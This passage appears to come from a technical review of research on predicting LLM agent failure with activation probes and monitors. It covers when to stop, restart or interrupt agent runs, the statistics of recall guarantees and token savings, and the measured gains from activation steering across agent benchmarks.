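A within-task score close to the pooled 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft would show that the probe distinguishes attempts at the same task after a single action. A score near 0.5 would mean that it had mostly detected hard recipes. Given the coding results and Bulut's, the lower score is more likely at step 1, but the models are small, so it can't be assumed.

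The WebShop results are harder to predict. For Qwen3-1.7B, the pooled AUROC rose sharply between steps 1 and 3, the opposite of the fading that Bulut observed. This may be because attempts diverge as the agent searches and clicks, or because the search results show how hard the task is, such as whether the shop has an obvious match for the request. Task difficulty would be much the same in every attempt, so information about it would raise the pooled AUROC without helping to tell attempts at the same task apart.

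A warning about difficulty can still be useful. If an agent fails every attempt at a task, stopping any of them saves computation without losing a success, but such tasks don't count toward the within-task AUROC. On tasks with both successes and failures, the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested had within-task AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, far below the 0.84 to 0.93 at which stopping runs became worthwhile in their simulations.

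## Acting on a warning: stopping, restarting or interrupting the agent

A probe scores each run, but an operator still has to decide how high a score should trigger an intervention and whether to stop the run, restart the task, or send the agent a message and let it continue. A missed failure wastes only the tokens the run would have used anyway, whereas a false alarm can turn a success into a failure. Stopping a run that would have succeeded leaves the task unsolved. Restarting it gives the agent another chance but discards a good attempt, and a message may lead the agent to abandon a correct plan.

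### A gate at each step

Ruan and colleagues place a gate at each of the first six steps. A gate stops the run if the probe's failure score is above the gate's threshold, so a run finishes only if it passes every gate it reaches. The operator chooses a target for success recall, the share of otherwise successful runs that the gates allow to finish. The researchers use 20% of the tasks to set thresholds, another 20% to choose a combination of gates, and the remaining 60% for testing.

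Suppose that 80 successful runs in the first group are still active at step 1, and that the gate should let at least 90% of successes through. A threshold that 72 of the 80 runs pass would meet this goal in the sample, but the true pass rate could be lower. Ruan and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. If k of n successful runs pass, the bound is the pass rate L at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time:

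P(k or more of n runs pass | pass rate L) = 0.05

With 80 runs, L reaches 0.90 only if at least 77 pass. The gate may therefore stop three of these runs, not eight.

If all n successful runs pass the gate, the equation becomes Lⁿ = 0.05, so L = 0.05^(1/n). Supporting a pass rate of 0.90 then takes at least 29 successful runs, 0.95 takes 59 and 0.98 takes 149. With too few successful runs, the gate is switched off and stops nothing. In TextCraft and WebShop, the first group contains only 160 runs, including failed ones, so a gate set to 0.98 is almost always off.

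The number of successful runs that pass every gate depends on whether the gates stop the same runs, so it can't be calculated from each gate's pass rate alone. Suppose 100 runs would succeed without any gates, and each of two gates, tested separately, would stop two of them. With both gates in place, 98 runs pass if the gates stop the same two runs, and 96 pass if they stop different ones. With six such gates, the number could be anywhere from 88 to 98.

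Ruan and colleagues therefore test combinations of gate settings. Each gate can have one of six required pass rates, from 0.85 to 1.0 (which switches the gate off), so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They simulate each combination on the second group of tasks, keep those whose success recall is at least two points above the target, and choose the one that saves the most tokens. If none qualifies, the system stops no runs.

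The two-point margin is needed because the best of thousands of combinations may have achieved its recall partly by luck. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random splits at each of eight targets. Recall on the test tasks fell below the target in 6 to 12 of the 20 splits without the margin, and in 1 to 4 with it. A 90% target therefore describes the average result, and an individual deployment can have lower recall.

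### What it takes to certify a recall promise

An operator who needs a stronger guarantee can freeze the chosen gates and test them on new runs. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for this test no matter how many combinations the researchers tried, because the new runs were not used to choose the gates.

The number of successful runs in the new sample limits what the operator can promise. With 114 successes, all of which survive, the lower bound on the survival rate is 0.05^(1/114), or about 0.974, so no probe can support a higher promise with this sample. A promise of 0.99 requires 299 successes. An agent that succeeds in 22% of its runs, as Qwen3-1.7B did in ALFWorld, would need about 1,350 runs to reach that number.

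These figures assume that the gates stop no successful runs. To certify 90% recall on 114 successful runs, the gates must let at least 109 of them (95.6%) finish. Gates whose true recall is exactly 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Certification is optional in Ruan and colleagues' method, and their reported savings come from gates chosen with the two-point margin. An operator who wanted to certify 90% recall would probably have to use stricter gates and accept savings closer to those at the 95% target.

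### Tokens saved

The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on the test tasks, averaged over 20 random splits. The single gate is the best rule that can stop runs at only one step.

| Environment | Model | Six gates, 90% recall | Single gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
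| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |

Using several gates helps most when the signal comes late. The WebShop probe for Llama-3.2-3B was near chance for the first two steps, and the search could leave the gates at those steps off and stop runs later. The savings vary a lot between splits. For example, the 41.5% saving has a standard deviation of 15.8 points.

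The scores used for this table combine activations with the five behavioural features of Ruan and colleagues' simple monitor. Most of the savings seem to come from the activations. At the 95% target, an activation probe alone saved 41.6% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, while the behavioural features alone saved 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%.

The gates saved much less in ALFWorld. For Qwen-2.5-7B they saved 19.7% at the 90% target and 10.7% at the 95% target, and for Qwen3-1.7B only 4.3% and 2.4%. The weaker model fails more often, so it has more tokens to save, but its 106 successes leave only about 21 for setting thresholds. That is enough to support a pass rate of 0.85 but not 0.90. Ruan and colleagues present this as the method failing safely, which is fair, but the method still needs many successes, and these are hard to collect from agents that rarely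 succeed.

The study measures savings in generated tokens, not in time or money. According to the study, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can export activations during a run, but this currently involves writing them to shared storage and turning off an optimisation called chunked prefill. Nobody has yet measured how much of the savings would remain after these changes.

Collecting the training runs also has a cost. Ruan and colleagues give the number of deployed runs needed to recover it:

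N = C_data / (s · C − C_mon)

C_data is the one-time cost of the data and training, C is the average cost of a run, s is the share of tokens saved, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one run. If C_data equaled the cost of 800 average runs and monitoring were free, the system would pay for itself after about 1,330 runs if it saved 60.2% of tokens, and after about 3,240 if it saved 24.7%.

### Whether stopping solves more tasks

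Ruan and colleagues did not test what an agent could achieve with the saved tokens. A simple calculation looks encouraging. If stopping saves a share s of the tokens and loses a share l of the successes, and the operator spends the saved tokens on more runs of the same mix of tasks, the number of successful runs is multiplied by

(1 − l) / (1 − s)

If stopping loses 10% of successes, the same budget produces 2.26 times as many successful runs when savings are 60.2%, and 1.20 times as many when savings are 24.7%. Stopping increases the number of successful runs whenever the percentage saved is larger than the percentage of successes lost.

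However, this counts every success, including repeated successes on the same task. Suppose an agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. If all runs are equally long, a monitor that stops every run on the unsolvable tasks can save up to half the tokens without losing any successes. But the agent would still solve only five tasks if it used the saved tokens for more runs.

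Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how many different tasks an agent solves on a fixed token budget, using recorded runs by Laguna-XS.2 on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task, and the simulation randomly draws one of that task's ten recorded runs and subtracts the run's tokens from the budget. If the run succeeded, the policy can't pick that task again.

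The starting policy, budgeted Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate of each task's chance of success. It draws a plausible value from each estimate, divides it by the task's average cost and picks the task with the highest result. The initial estimates came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on the same tasks. The researchers then added Cho and colleagues' behavioural monitor, which could stop a run after step 5. They tuned its threshold on another 250 tasks. For stopped runs, they counted only the tokens used before the stop.

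Runs with the monitor added solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget. All the 95% confidence intervals included zero, so the monitor may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. Using the monitor without choosing tasks by difficulty solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, and no more than taking the tasks in turn. Information about difficulty was very useful. In a separate test on all 500 tasks with Qwen3.6 and a budget of 2 million tokens, Thompson sampling solved 162 tasks, while taking them in turn solved 53. However, the policies were told each task's average token use, which an operator would not know for a new task.

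In simulations of monitors with different within-task AUROCs (scores that compare only runs of the same task), stopping began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and at about 0.93 with 5 million. Monitors that made more of their errors on hard tasks needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million. A likely reason is that a policy with a small budget uses it on easy tasks that take few tokens, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

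These results are compatible with Ruan and colleagues' savings because the two studies measure different quantities. Ruan and colleagues measure tokens saved compared with finishing every run, and a monitor can save many tokens by detecting hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' replay measures additional tasks solved compared with a policy that already avoids hard tasks, so a monitor has to detect bad runs among the tasks worth attempting. The number of tokens saved is more relevant to an operator who has a constant supply of new tasks and can give up on hard ones, while the replay is more relevant to one who has to finish a fixed list.

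The studies also differ in their agents, environments and monitors, and neither tested the other's method. The replay used no activation probe, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' probes would probably not have done better, since their average within-task AUROC on Laguna's runs was only 0.513. The replay also can't show how a live agent would react to an intervention. This matters little for stopping, which ends the run, but a great deal for the other responses to a warning.

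### Restarting the task

Restarting helps most when a run failed through bad luck and least when the task is too hard. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested restarts on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each task five times. Their monitor is a separate 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the issue and the last eight steps, not the agent's activations. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps.

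Stopping runs on a warning, alone, saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents when thresholds were set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. One of the agents was Gemini 3 Flash, whose activations outsiders cannot read. For Qwen3.6-27B, stopping on a warning saved 20.4% of tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counts steps.

For restarts, Wang and colleagues used looser thresholds, which stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. They compared two kinds of restart, both of which begin with an empty history. In a cold restart, the agent gets nothing from the first attempt. In the other, it can inspect the code edits from the stopped run and choose whether to apply them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the reported percentages correspond to 500 runs, of which 333 would have succeeded without intervention. The monitor stopped 194 runs, including 114 that would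 have failed and 80 that would have succeeded.

| | Old edits available | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be failures that succeeded after the restart | 33 of 114 | 23 of 114 |
| Would-be successes that failed after the restart | 7 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Net change in successful runs | +26 | +1 |
| Success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| Net extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

Only 20% of the runs that would have failed succeeded after a cold restart, so most of these failures were not just bad luck. Cold restarts gained almost nothing overall because restarts after false alarms lost about as many successes as the other restarts gained. Keeping the edits helped mainly by reducing the number of lost successes from 22 to seven.

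The gain was smaller for the other two agents tested, at most 4.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 3.0 for Gemma4-31B. Wang and colleagues did not test whether restarting is a better use of the extra tokens than running second complete attempts and choosing the better result. Their method could also work with an activation probe as the trigger, but they did not test one.

An even simpler trigger is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the model estimates that it cannot succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had the highest savings but also the highest rate of false stops, at 6.6%. The token savings are shares of the tokens in failed runs only, so they are not comparable with Ruan and colleagues' shares of all tokens.

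### When interrupting does more harm than good

Like stopping the agent, sending it a message can turn a success into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model as a critic that reads the agent's steps and predicts failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

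On 100 HotpotQA questions, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. No version of the intervention improved any of the three agents on this benchmark. Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 points, and GLM-4.7 at best did as well as it had without the intervention. On the assistant benchmark GAIA, every version made every agent worse.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a calculation that doesn't depend on how the intervention works. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention. Let r be the share of these failures that become successes when the system is switched on, and d the share of the original successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

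Δ = p · r − (1 − p) · d

The first term counts the recovered tasks and the second the disrupted ones. The change is positive when p · r > (1 − p) · d. Adding p · d to both sides gives p · (r + d) > d, so interrupting helps only if

p > p* = d / (r + d)

An intervention that helps on hard tasks can hurt on easier ones. If it recovers 20% of failures (r = 0.2) and disrupts 30% of successes (d = 0.3), it produces a net gain only when the agent's failure rate is above the threshold p* = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. When the agent would fail 70 of 100 tasks, the intervention recovers 14 and disrupts 9 of the 30 successes, a net gain of five. When the agent would fail only 50, it recovers 10 and disrupts 15, a net loss of five.

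A more accurate monitor would lower d by interrupting fewer good runs, but the gain from accuracy is limited. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the effect of intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, which makes d zero. In this estimate, success on HotpotQA rose by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Since Δ is then p · r, the agents recovered from about 11% to 18% of their failures.

The critic may also be less informative than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. That score pools 1,372 samples from only 21 test tasks, so it could partly reflect which tasks were hard. For Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at random steps at the same rate. The critic's choice of when to interrupt therefore made little difference.

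Timing did matter in another way, because nearly all the harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, in runs where it would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After an intervention undid one action, the agent sometimes gave up a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered further interventions. A rule that allowed random interventions only after step 5 reached 53%. The harm from early interventions is a problem for early warning, because the earliest alarms leave the most time to act.

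The researchers recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using such a system. In their own pilot, with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the failure rate was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. These values give a p* of 82%, which is below the failure rate, so they predicted a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% (p-value 0.014).

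However, a pilot this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs, in which the system recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for r extends down to about 7%, which would make p* 89%, the same as the observed failure rate. The prediction turned out to be right, but the pilot data could not rule out that the intervention would have no benefit.

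Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding. They tested an existing method in which Claude Sonnet 4 monitors an agent and sends it written feedback. The method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. More detailed feedback does not reliably help either. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

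### A probe that triggers a prompt

The interruptions described so far all relied on monitors that read text. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, used an activation probe instead. When the probe detects that the model is looping, drifting or stuck, the system adds guidance to the model's next prompt. They tested it with Gemma 4 E4B on six reasoning tasks, such as the liar paradox, the ship of Theseus and choosing a database. Each task had three six-step runs with the probe and three without. The model had no environment to act in, and its answers were scored from 0 to 10 for quality, not for whether it completed a task.

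The probe's average effect on quality across the six tasks was a Cohen's d of +0.471 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores). The individual effects were +2.04, +0.87, +0.73, 0, 0 and −0.82. Without the liar paradox task, which had the largest effect, the average would be about +0.16. Treating the six tasks as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the average of roughly −0.6 to +1.5, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

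The evidence for the probe is just as thin. Its best AUROC, 0.840, comes from a session before the six-task experiment, with 35 examples, ten of them labelled as degraded. The data for the six-task experiment had 32 examples, only three of them degraded, which was too few to compute a cross-validated AUROC. The abstract reports the 0.840 and the +0.471 together, but Khan and Khan did not measure the accuracy of the probe that produced the +0.471.

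Khan and Khan acknowledge most of these limits and describe the work as a feasibility study. They note that Gemma produced both the training labels and the quality scores, that the probe's training and test tasks came from the same collection, and that they ran no significance tests. They also report that in several experiments the monitored model matched or beat the baseline even though the system never intervened. They tentatively call this a "presence effect" and list random variation and biased self-assessment among the possible explanations. Random variation is the simplest explanation, and it could also account for the main result.

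Khan and Khan's probe added no measurable time, while having the model assess its own recent steps added about 11%. The main problem in Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, however, was that agents rarely recovered after an interruption. Khan and Khan's study has no task outcomes from which to calculate r and d, so we can't tell whether a probe-triggered prompt works better.

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a related study on reasoning, used a probe to decide when a student model should ask a teacher model a question. Before the teacher replied, the probe could already predict whether the final answer would be correct. Whether asking helped depended largely on the student's self-consistency, so here too an informative probe was not enough to make the intervention work.

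## Steering an agent toward success: the method and the measured gains

Steering changes an agent's activations directly, unlike restarts and messages, which change what it reads. Few researchers have measured whether steering helps agents complete more tasks.

### Building a direction and adding it

The usual method starts with two sets of activations from the same layer, one recorded at successful steps and one at failing steps. The simplest direction is the difference between their averages:

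v = (mean of h over successful steps) − (mean of h over failing steps)

Suppose activations had only two entries. If they average (4, 1) over successful steps and (1, 1) over failing steps, then v is the difference, (3, 0). Steering with a positive coefficient raises the first entry and leaves the second unchanged.

Another method starts from pairs, such as a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. The researcher computes the difference d_i between the two activations in each pair, then finds the direction u of length one that maximises

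Σ (u · d_i)²

This direction is the first principal component of the pairs after each pair is centred on its midpoint. Because of the square, u and −u score equally, so the researcher must choose the sign that points toward success. The square also means that large differences raise the score even when their signs vary across pairs. If half the pairs differ by +10 along one entry and half by −10, the mean difference in that entry is zero, but the principal component may still point along it.

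The researcher then chooses a layer, the steps at which to add the vector, and the coefficient α. Trying 32 layers, nine steps and five coefficients gives 1,440 settings. With 100 trial tasks and a success rate near 60%, each setting's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of the 1,440 could easily look 10 points better than it is. The final comparison therefore needs tasks that were not used to choose the setting, just as it does when choosing a probe's layer.

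If α is too small, the model's most likely next token stays the same, so an agent that always picks that token issues the same commands as before. If α is too large, the activations leave the range that later layers normally receive, and the model may repeat itself or break the command format. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas (2025) studied 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that the expression of a trait increased with α up to a point and then declined. Larger training sets allowed stronger steering. None of the behaviours was success at a multi-step task, so the best α for an agent has to be found by measuring task results.

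Those results should include the tasks that the agent solves without steering but fails with it. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) points out that a vector applied indiscriminately may interfere with behaviour that needs no correction. Steering every run therefore puts at risk the runs that would have succeeded anyway, as does interrupting every run.

### A single push in ScienceWorld

Kaur and colleagues tested steering on the Llama-2-7B agent they had fine-tuned for ScienceWorld. They computed the steering direction with representation engineering, an existing method designed for single prompts. They applied the direction once, at step 3, with a coefficient of 0.025, and report a 1.1% gain in accuracy.

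They do not name the layer or give the vector's length, so we cannot tell from the coefficient how much the steering changed the activation. For example, an activation with 4,096 entries of typical size 0.5 has a length of 32. Adding 0.025 times a vector of length one would move it by less than 0.1% of its length, but a longer vector would move it further. After step 3, the steering could affect the run only through what it had already changed, such as a thought in the history or the object the agent was holding.

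They say they chose step 3 because successful and failing runs begin to diverge there. This is hard to reconcile with their probes, which already separated the two with 100% accuracy at step 2 in ScienceWorld.

Kaur and colleagues call the gain "competitive" with three more expensive methods, for which they list gains of 2.8%, 4.2% and 6.8% on the same test settings:

- Best-of-N sampling runs the agent several times on each task and keeps the best result.
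- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds the agent's own successful runs to its training data.
- Direct preference optimisation trains the agent to favour better runs over worse ones.

The steering gain is about two-fifths of the first figure, a quarter of the second and a sixth of the third, so "competitive" is too strong a description of steering on task performance alone.

A stronger argument for steering is that it takes less compute, at least compared with best-of-N. Steering takes one run and one vector addition, while best-of-N took ten complete runs per task in *Trial and Error* (2024), which also tested a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent in ScienceWorld. Best-of-N also kept the run with the highest reward, and although a simulator provides that reward, an agent in use usually doesn't have it.

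Steering's advantage over the two training methods is less clear because steering also takes computation to set up. If Kaur and colleagues used five continuations to label a step, labelling only step 3 of the 554 runs left after fine-tuning took 2,770 continuations. The preference method in *Trial and Error* used two rounds of one run per training task, or 2,966 runs, plus training on eight A100 graphics processors. Once trained, the agent needs no more computation per run than before.

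The comparison figures may also come from a different experiment. Two of them match the gains in average reward that *Trial and Error* reports for familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and the third is close. Kaur and colleagues do not say where the figures come from, so the match could be a coincidence. The table compares them with the gains in *Trial and Error*, in percentage points.

| Method | Listed beside steering's 1.1 | Average reward, familiar tasks | Success rate, familiar tasks | Average reward, unfamiliar tasks |
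|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Preference optimisation | 6.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 |

If the figures do come from there, the test sets were different. *Trial and Error* used 194 familiar and 241 unfamiliar tasks, while the steering study used 360 and 165. In the table, Best-of-N raised the average reward on familiar tasks but not the success rate, so readers can't compare 1.1 with the other numbers without knowing how "accuracy" is defined.

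Kaur and colleagues illustrate the effect of steering with two tasks. In one, the agent had to focus on a thermometer, then on an unknown substance, and then put the substance in the correct box for its temperature. The unsteered agent did the steps in the wrong order and got stuck in a loop, acting as if it already held the thermometer. The steered agent did them in the right order and finished. In the other task, which was to grow a plant until it could reproduce, the unsteered agent began correctly but later drifted off course. These examples don't show how often steering corrects a run. Kaur and colleagues also give no example or count of tasks that the agent solved only without steering.

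### Whether 1.1 points could be noise

The paper gives no baseline score, repeated runs, confidence interval or test with a random vector. The size of the test sets still allows a rough calculation. Suppose the result covers all 525 test tasks, the agent succeeds on about 60% of them, and the steered and unsteered results are independent. The standard error of the difference is then

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 525) ≈ 0.030

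or 3.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for a gain of 1.1 points runs from about −4.8 to +7.0. A success rate of 70% would lower the standard error only to 2.8 points. Under these assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.1 points would require about 31,000 runs with steering and as many without.

Repeated runs of coding agents vary by similar amounts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because of factors such as rounding and how the server groups requests. At this setting, one Qwen3-32B agent scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. ScienceWorld runs are shorter and may vary less, but Bjarnason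 and colleagues found that the coding runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Pairing the runs can make the test much more sensitive. If the researchers ran the same tasks with and without steering, tasks with the same outcome both times add nothing to the difference. Let b be the number of tasks gained, c the number lost and n the total. The standard error becomes

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

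If accuracy means the share of tasks completed, a gain of 1.1 percentage points on 525 tasks is a net gain of six tasks. The table shows three ways to reach that net gain, with p-values from a two-sided sign test.

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.6 points | 0.11 |
| 29 | 23 | 1.4 points | 0.49 |

Only the first row would be significant at the usual 5% level. A split of seven tasks gained and one lost would not be (p = 0.07). If the 1.1 points refer to the 360 familiar tasks alone, the net gain is four tasks, which is not significant even with no losses (p = 0.125). The first row is possible, because a small push at one step may well have changed very few outcomes. The numbers of tasks gained and lost would show whether the gain is significant, and the researchers could get them from their existing logs if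 they kept the results for each task.

ScienceWorld's partial credit could also reduce the noise. If "accuracy" means average reward, the paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences in reward, divided by √525. For a gain of 1.1 points to be at least twice its standard error, that standard deviation would have to be 0.126 or less, so steering would have to leave the reward almost unchanged on most tasks.

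The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, no effect or some harm.

### Vectors built from an agent's past runs

*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results on steering text agents. It treats steering as a form of memory. An agent usually stores lessons from earlier tasks as text and reads them before a new task, which takes up part of its context. Zhao and colleagues store the lessons as activations instead.

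The model first attempted each training task 16 times. One kind of contrast compares the last-token activations of a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. Using the same task cancels out its difficulty, but because the activations come from the end of the run, the contrast may partly encode that the task is finished or that the run was long.

The other contrast needs only failed runs. The researchers use simple rules to label each step as bad if it repeats a command or triggers an error message, and good otherwise. They then average the activations over the tokens in each group. They acknowledge that these rules label wrong decisions as good if they look sensible.

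When a new task arrives, a search tool finds the eight most similar training tasks. If successful runs on these tasks were more than 1.5 times the benchmark's average length, the system uses the contrast between good and bad steps. Otherwise it uses the contrast between successful and failed runs. The system then computes the first principal component of the chosen contrast and adds it at every generated token throughout the run, in layers 17 to 19 of the Qwen3 models and 46 to 48 of MiniCPM3-4B.

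The system limits the coefficient by measuring how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. It picks the largest candidate coefficient for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays below a threshold:

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / P_α(x))

P(x) is the probability of token x without steering, and P_α(x) is its probability with steering. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the threshold for D is 0.1. Steering that changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 is allowed because D is about 0.04, but changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 is not allowed because D is about 0.23.

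This protects good behaviour but can also block a correction. If the model assigns a bad command a probability of 99%, lowering that to 49% gives a D of about 0.66.

Zhao and colleagues tested three models in ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent moves and handles objects. Unlike Kaur's agent, the models were not fine-tuned for these tasks. The table shows scores without and with steering. ALFWorld scores are success rates, and the others are average rewards out of 100.

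| Environment | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.9 → 31.3 | 30.6 → 40.3 | 39.6 → 56.7 |
| WebShop | 32.2 → 43.5 | 44.8 → 48.0 | 46.3 → 48.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.3 → 8.7 | 18.4 → 18.2 | 25.0 → 26.1 |
| BabyAI | 27.0 → 31.9 | 18.8 → 19.0 | 11.7 → 14.3 |

The score rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. The ALFWorld percentages are all consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, which would mean that steering raised the number of tasks Qwen3-8B solved from 53 to 76. If we treat the results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 17.2-point gain is about 5 to 29 points. The intervals for the two smaller models include zero, but all three models improved, and the gains together are unlikely to be due to chance.

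In ScienceWorld, the changes were +1.4, −0.2 and +1.1 points. The effect there could be zero, and it was no larger than the one Kaur and colleagues report from a single push, even with retrieved vectors and a push at every token.

The study also compares the method with written memory and with two kinds of fixed vector, CAA and Mass-Mean. Each fixed vector is a mean difference computed over the whole dataset and applied to every task. "Workflows" are written procedures that the agent reads. The scores are averages over the four environments.

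| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| Fixed vector (CAA) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Fixed vector (Mass-Mean) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Neural Procedural Memory with workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Fixed vectors either made little difference or made performance much worse. With CAA, Qwen3-8B's average reward in WebShop fell from 46.3 to 20.7. Retrieving vectors for similar tasks seems to help, but some of the advantage could come from a limit on the vectors' strength, because the paper does not establish that the fixed vectors had the same limit.

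Written workflows had a higher average than steering for all three models, so they are the stronger option for an operator who can add text to the agent's context. Combining the two gave the highest averages, 1.8 to 4.0 points above workflows alone. But for MiniCPM3-4B in WebShop, adding steering to the workflows lowered the reward from 55.0 to 51.2.

Zhao and colleagues also tested each kind of contrast separately. The contrast between good and bad steps did well in ALFWorld, where agents often get stuck repeating an action, and the contrast between whole runs did better in WebShop. Their rule for choosing between the two made results steadier across environments, but the scores were sometimes lower than with the better contrast alone.

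The paper reports no random-vector control, repeated seeds or confidence intervals. The missing control matters most in ALFWorld, where the agent always chose the most likely next token. An agent that repeats a failed command can therefore get stuck in a loop, and almost any disturbance might break it. The fixed vectors raised Qwen3-8B's success rate there by 7.5 and 9.7 points, even though they helped little elsewhere. Testing a random vector of the same size would show how much of the 17.2-point gain depends on steering toward success.

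Steering also takes about as long to start as written memory, with both at about 293 milliseconds including the search for similar tasks. Reading the workflows raised the initial processing time from 63 to 280 milliseconds. With steering, initial processing took 71 milliseconds, but building the vector and choosing its strength took another 208. Steering does save context space, which becomes more valuable as the run gets longer.

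### Steering coding agents and robots

A fixed steering vector may help at one step and hurt at another. For example, a coding agent benefits from more investigation when a failure is unfamiliar, but not once it has enough evidence to make the repair. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore let a learning algorithm choose among several steering policies at every step. Before each choice, the algorithm receives a predicted reward for each policy, called a "hint", which can come from the activations. It receives the actual reward only when the task ends, as one total for all the choices.

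The algorithm corrects the hints using tasks in which it chose the same policy throughout, because it can attribute the total reward to one policy only in those tasks. It draws its random numbers once per task, which makes such tasks more common. Luan and colleagues prove a bound on its regret, the difference between its total reward and that of the best single policy in hindsight. The bound tightens as the hints become more accurate. They report that the method outperformed fixed steering and a simpler learning algorithm on two coding benchmarks.

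The proof does not show that steering improves an agent. An algorithm with no regret does as well as the best policy available to it, so if every policy does harm and "no steering" is not among the choices, the algorithm does harm too. The proof also assumes that the rewards at each step are fixed in advance, whatever the algorithm chooses, but in a real run, a different edit at step 3 changes what can succeed at step 4. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence than the theorem, and the most important comparison is with the unsteered agent.

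The largest reported gain comes from a robot. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested a navigation model that takes images and written instructions, in over 40 real-world trials across eight scenes. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, consistent with 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. The model always ran unsteered first, and the researchers applied steering only after an operator saw the model commit to a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop. If the steered total includes the trials that had already succeeded, steering could not have lowered the success rate.

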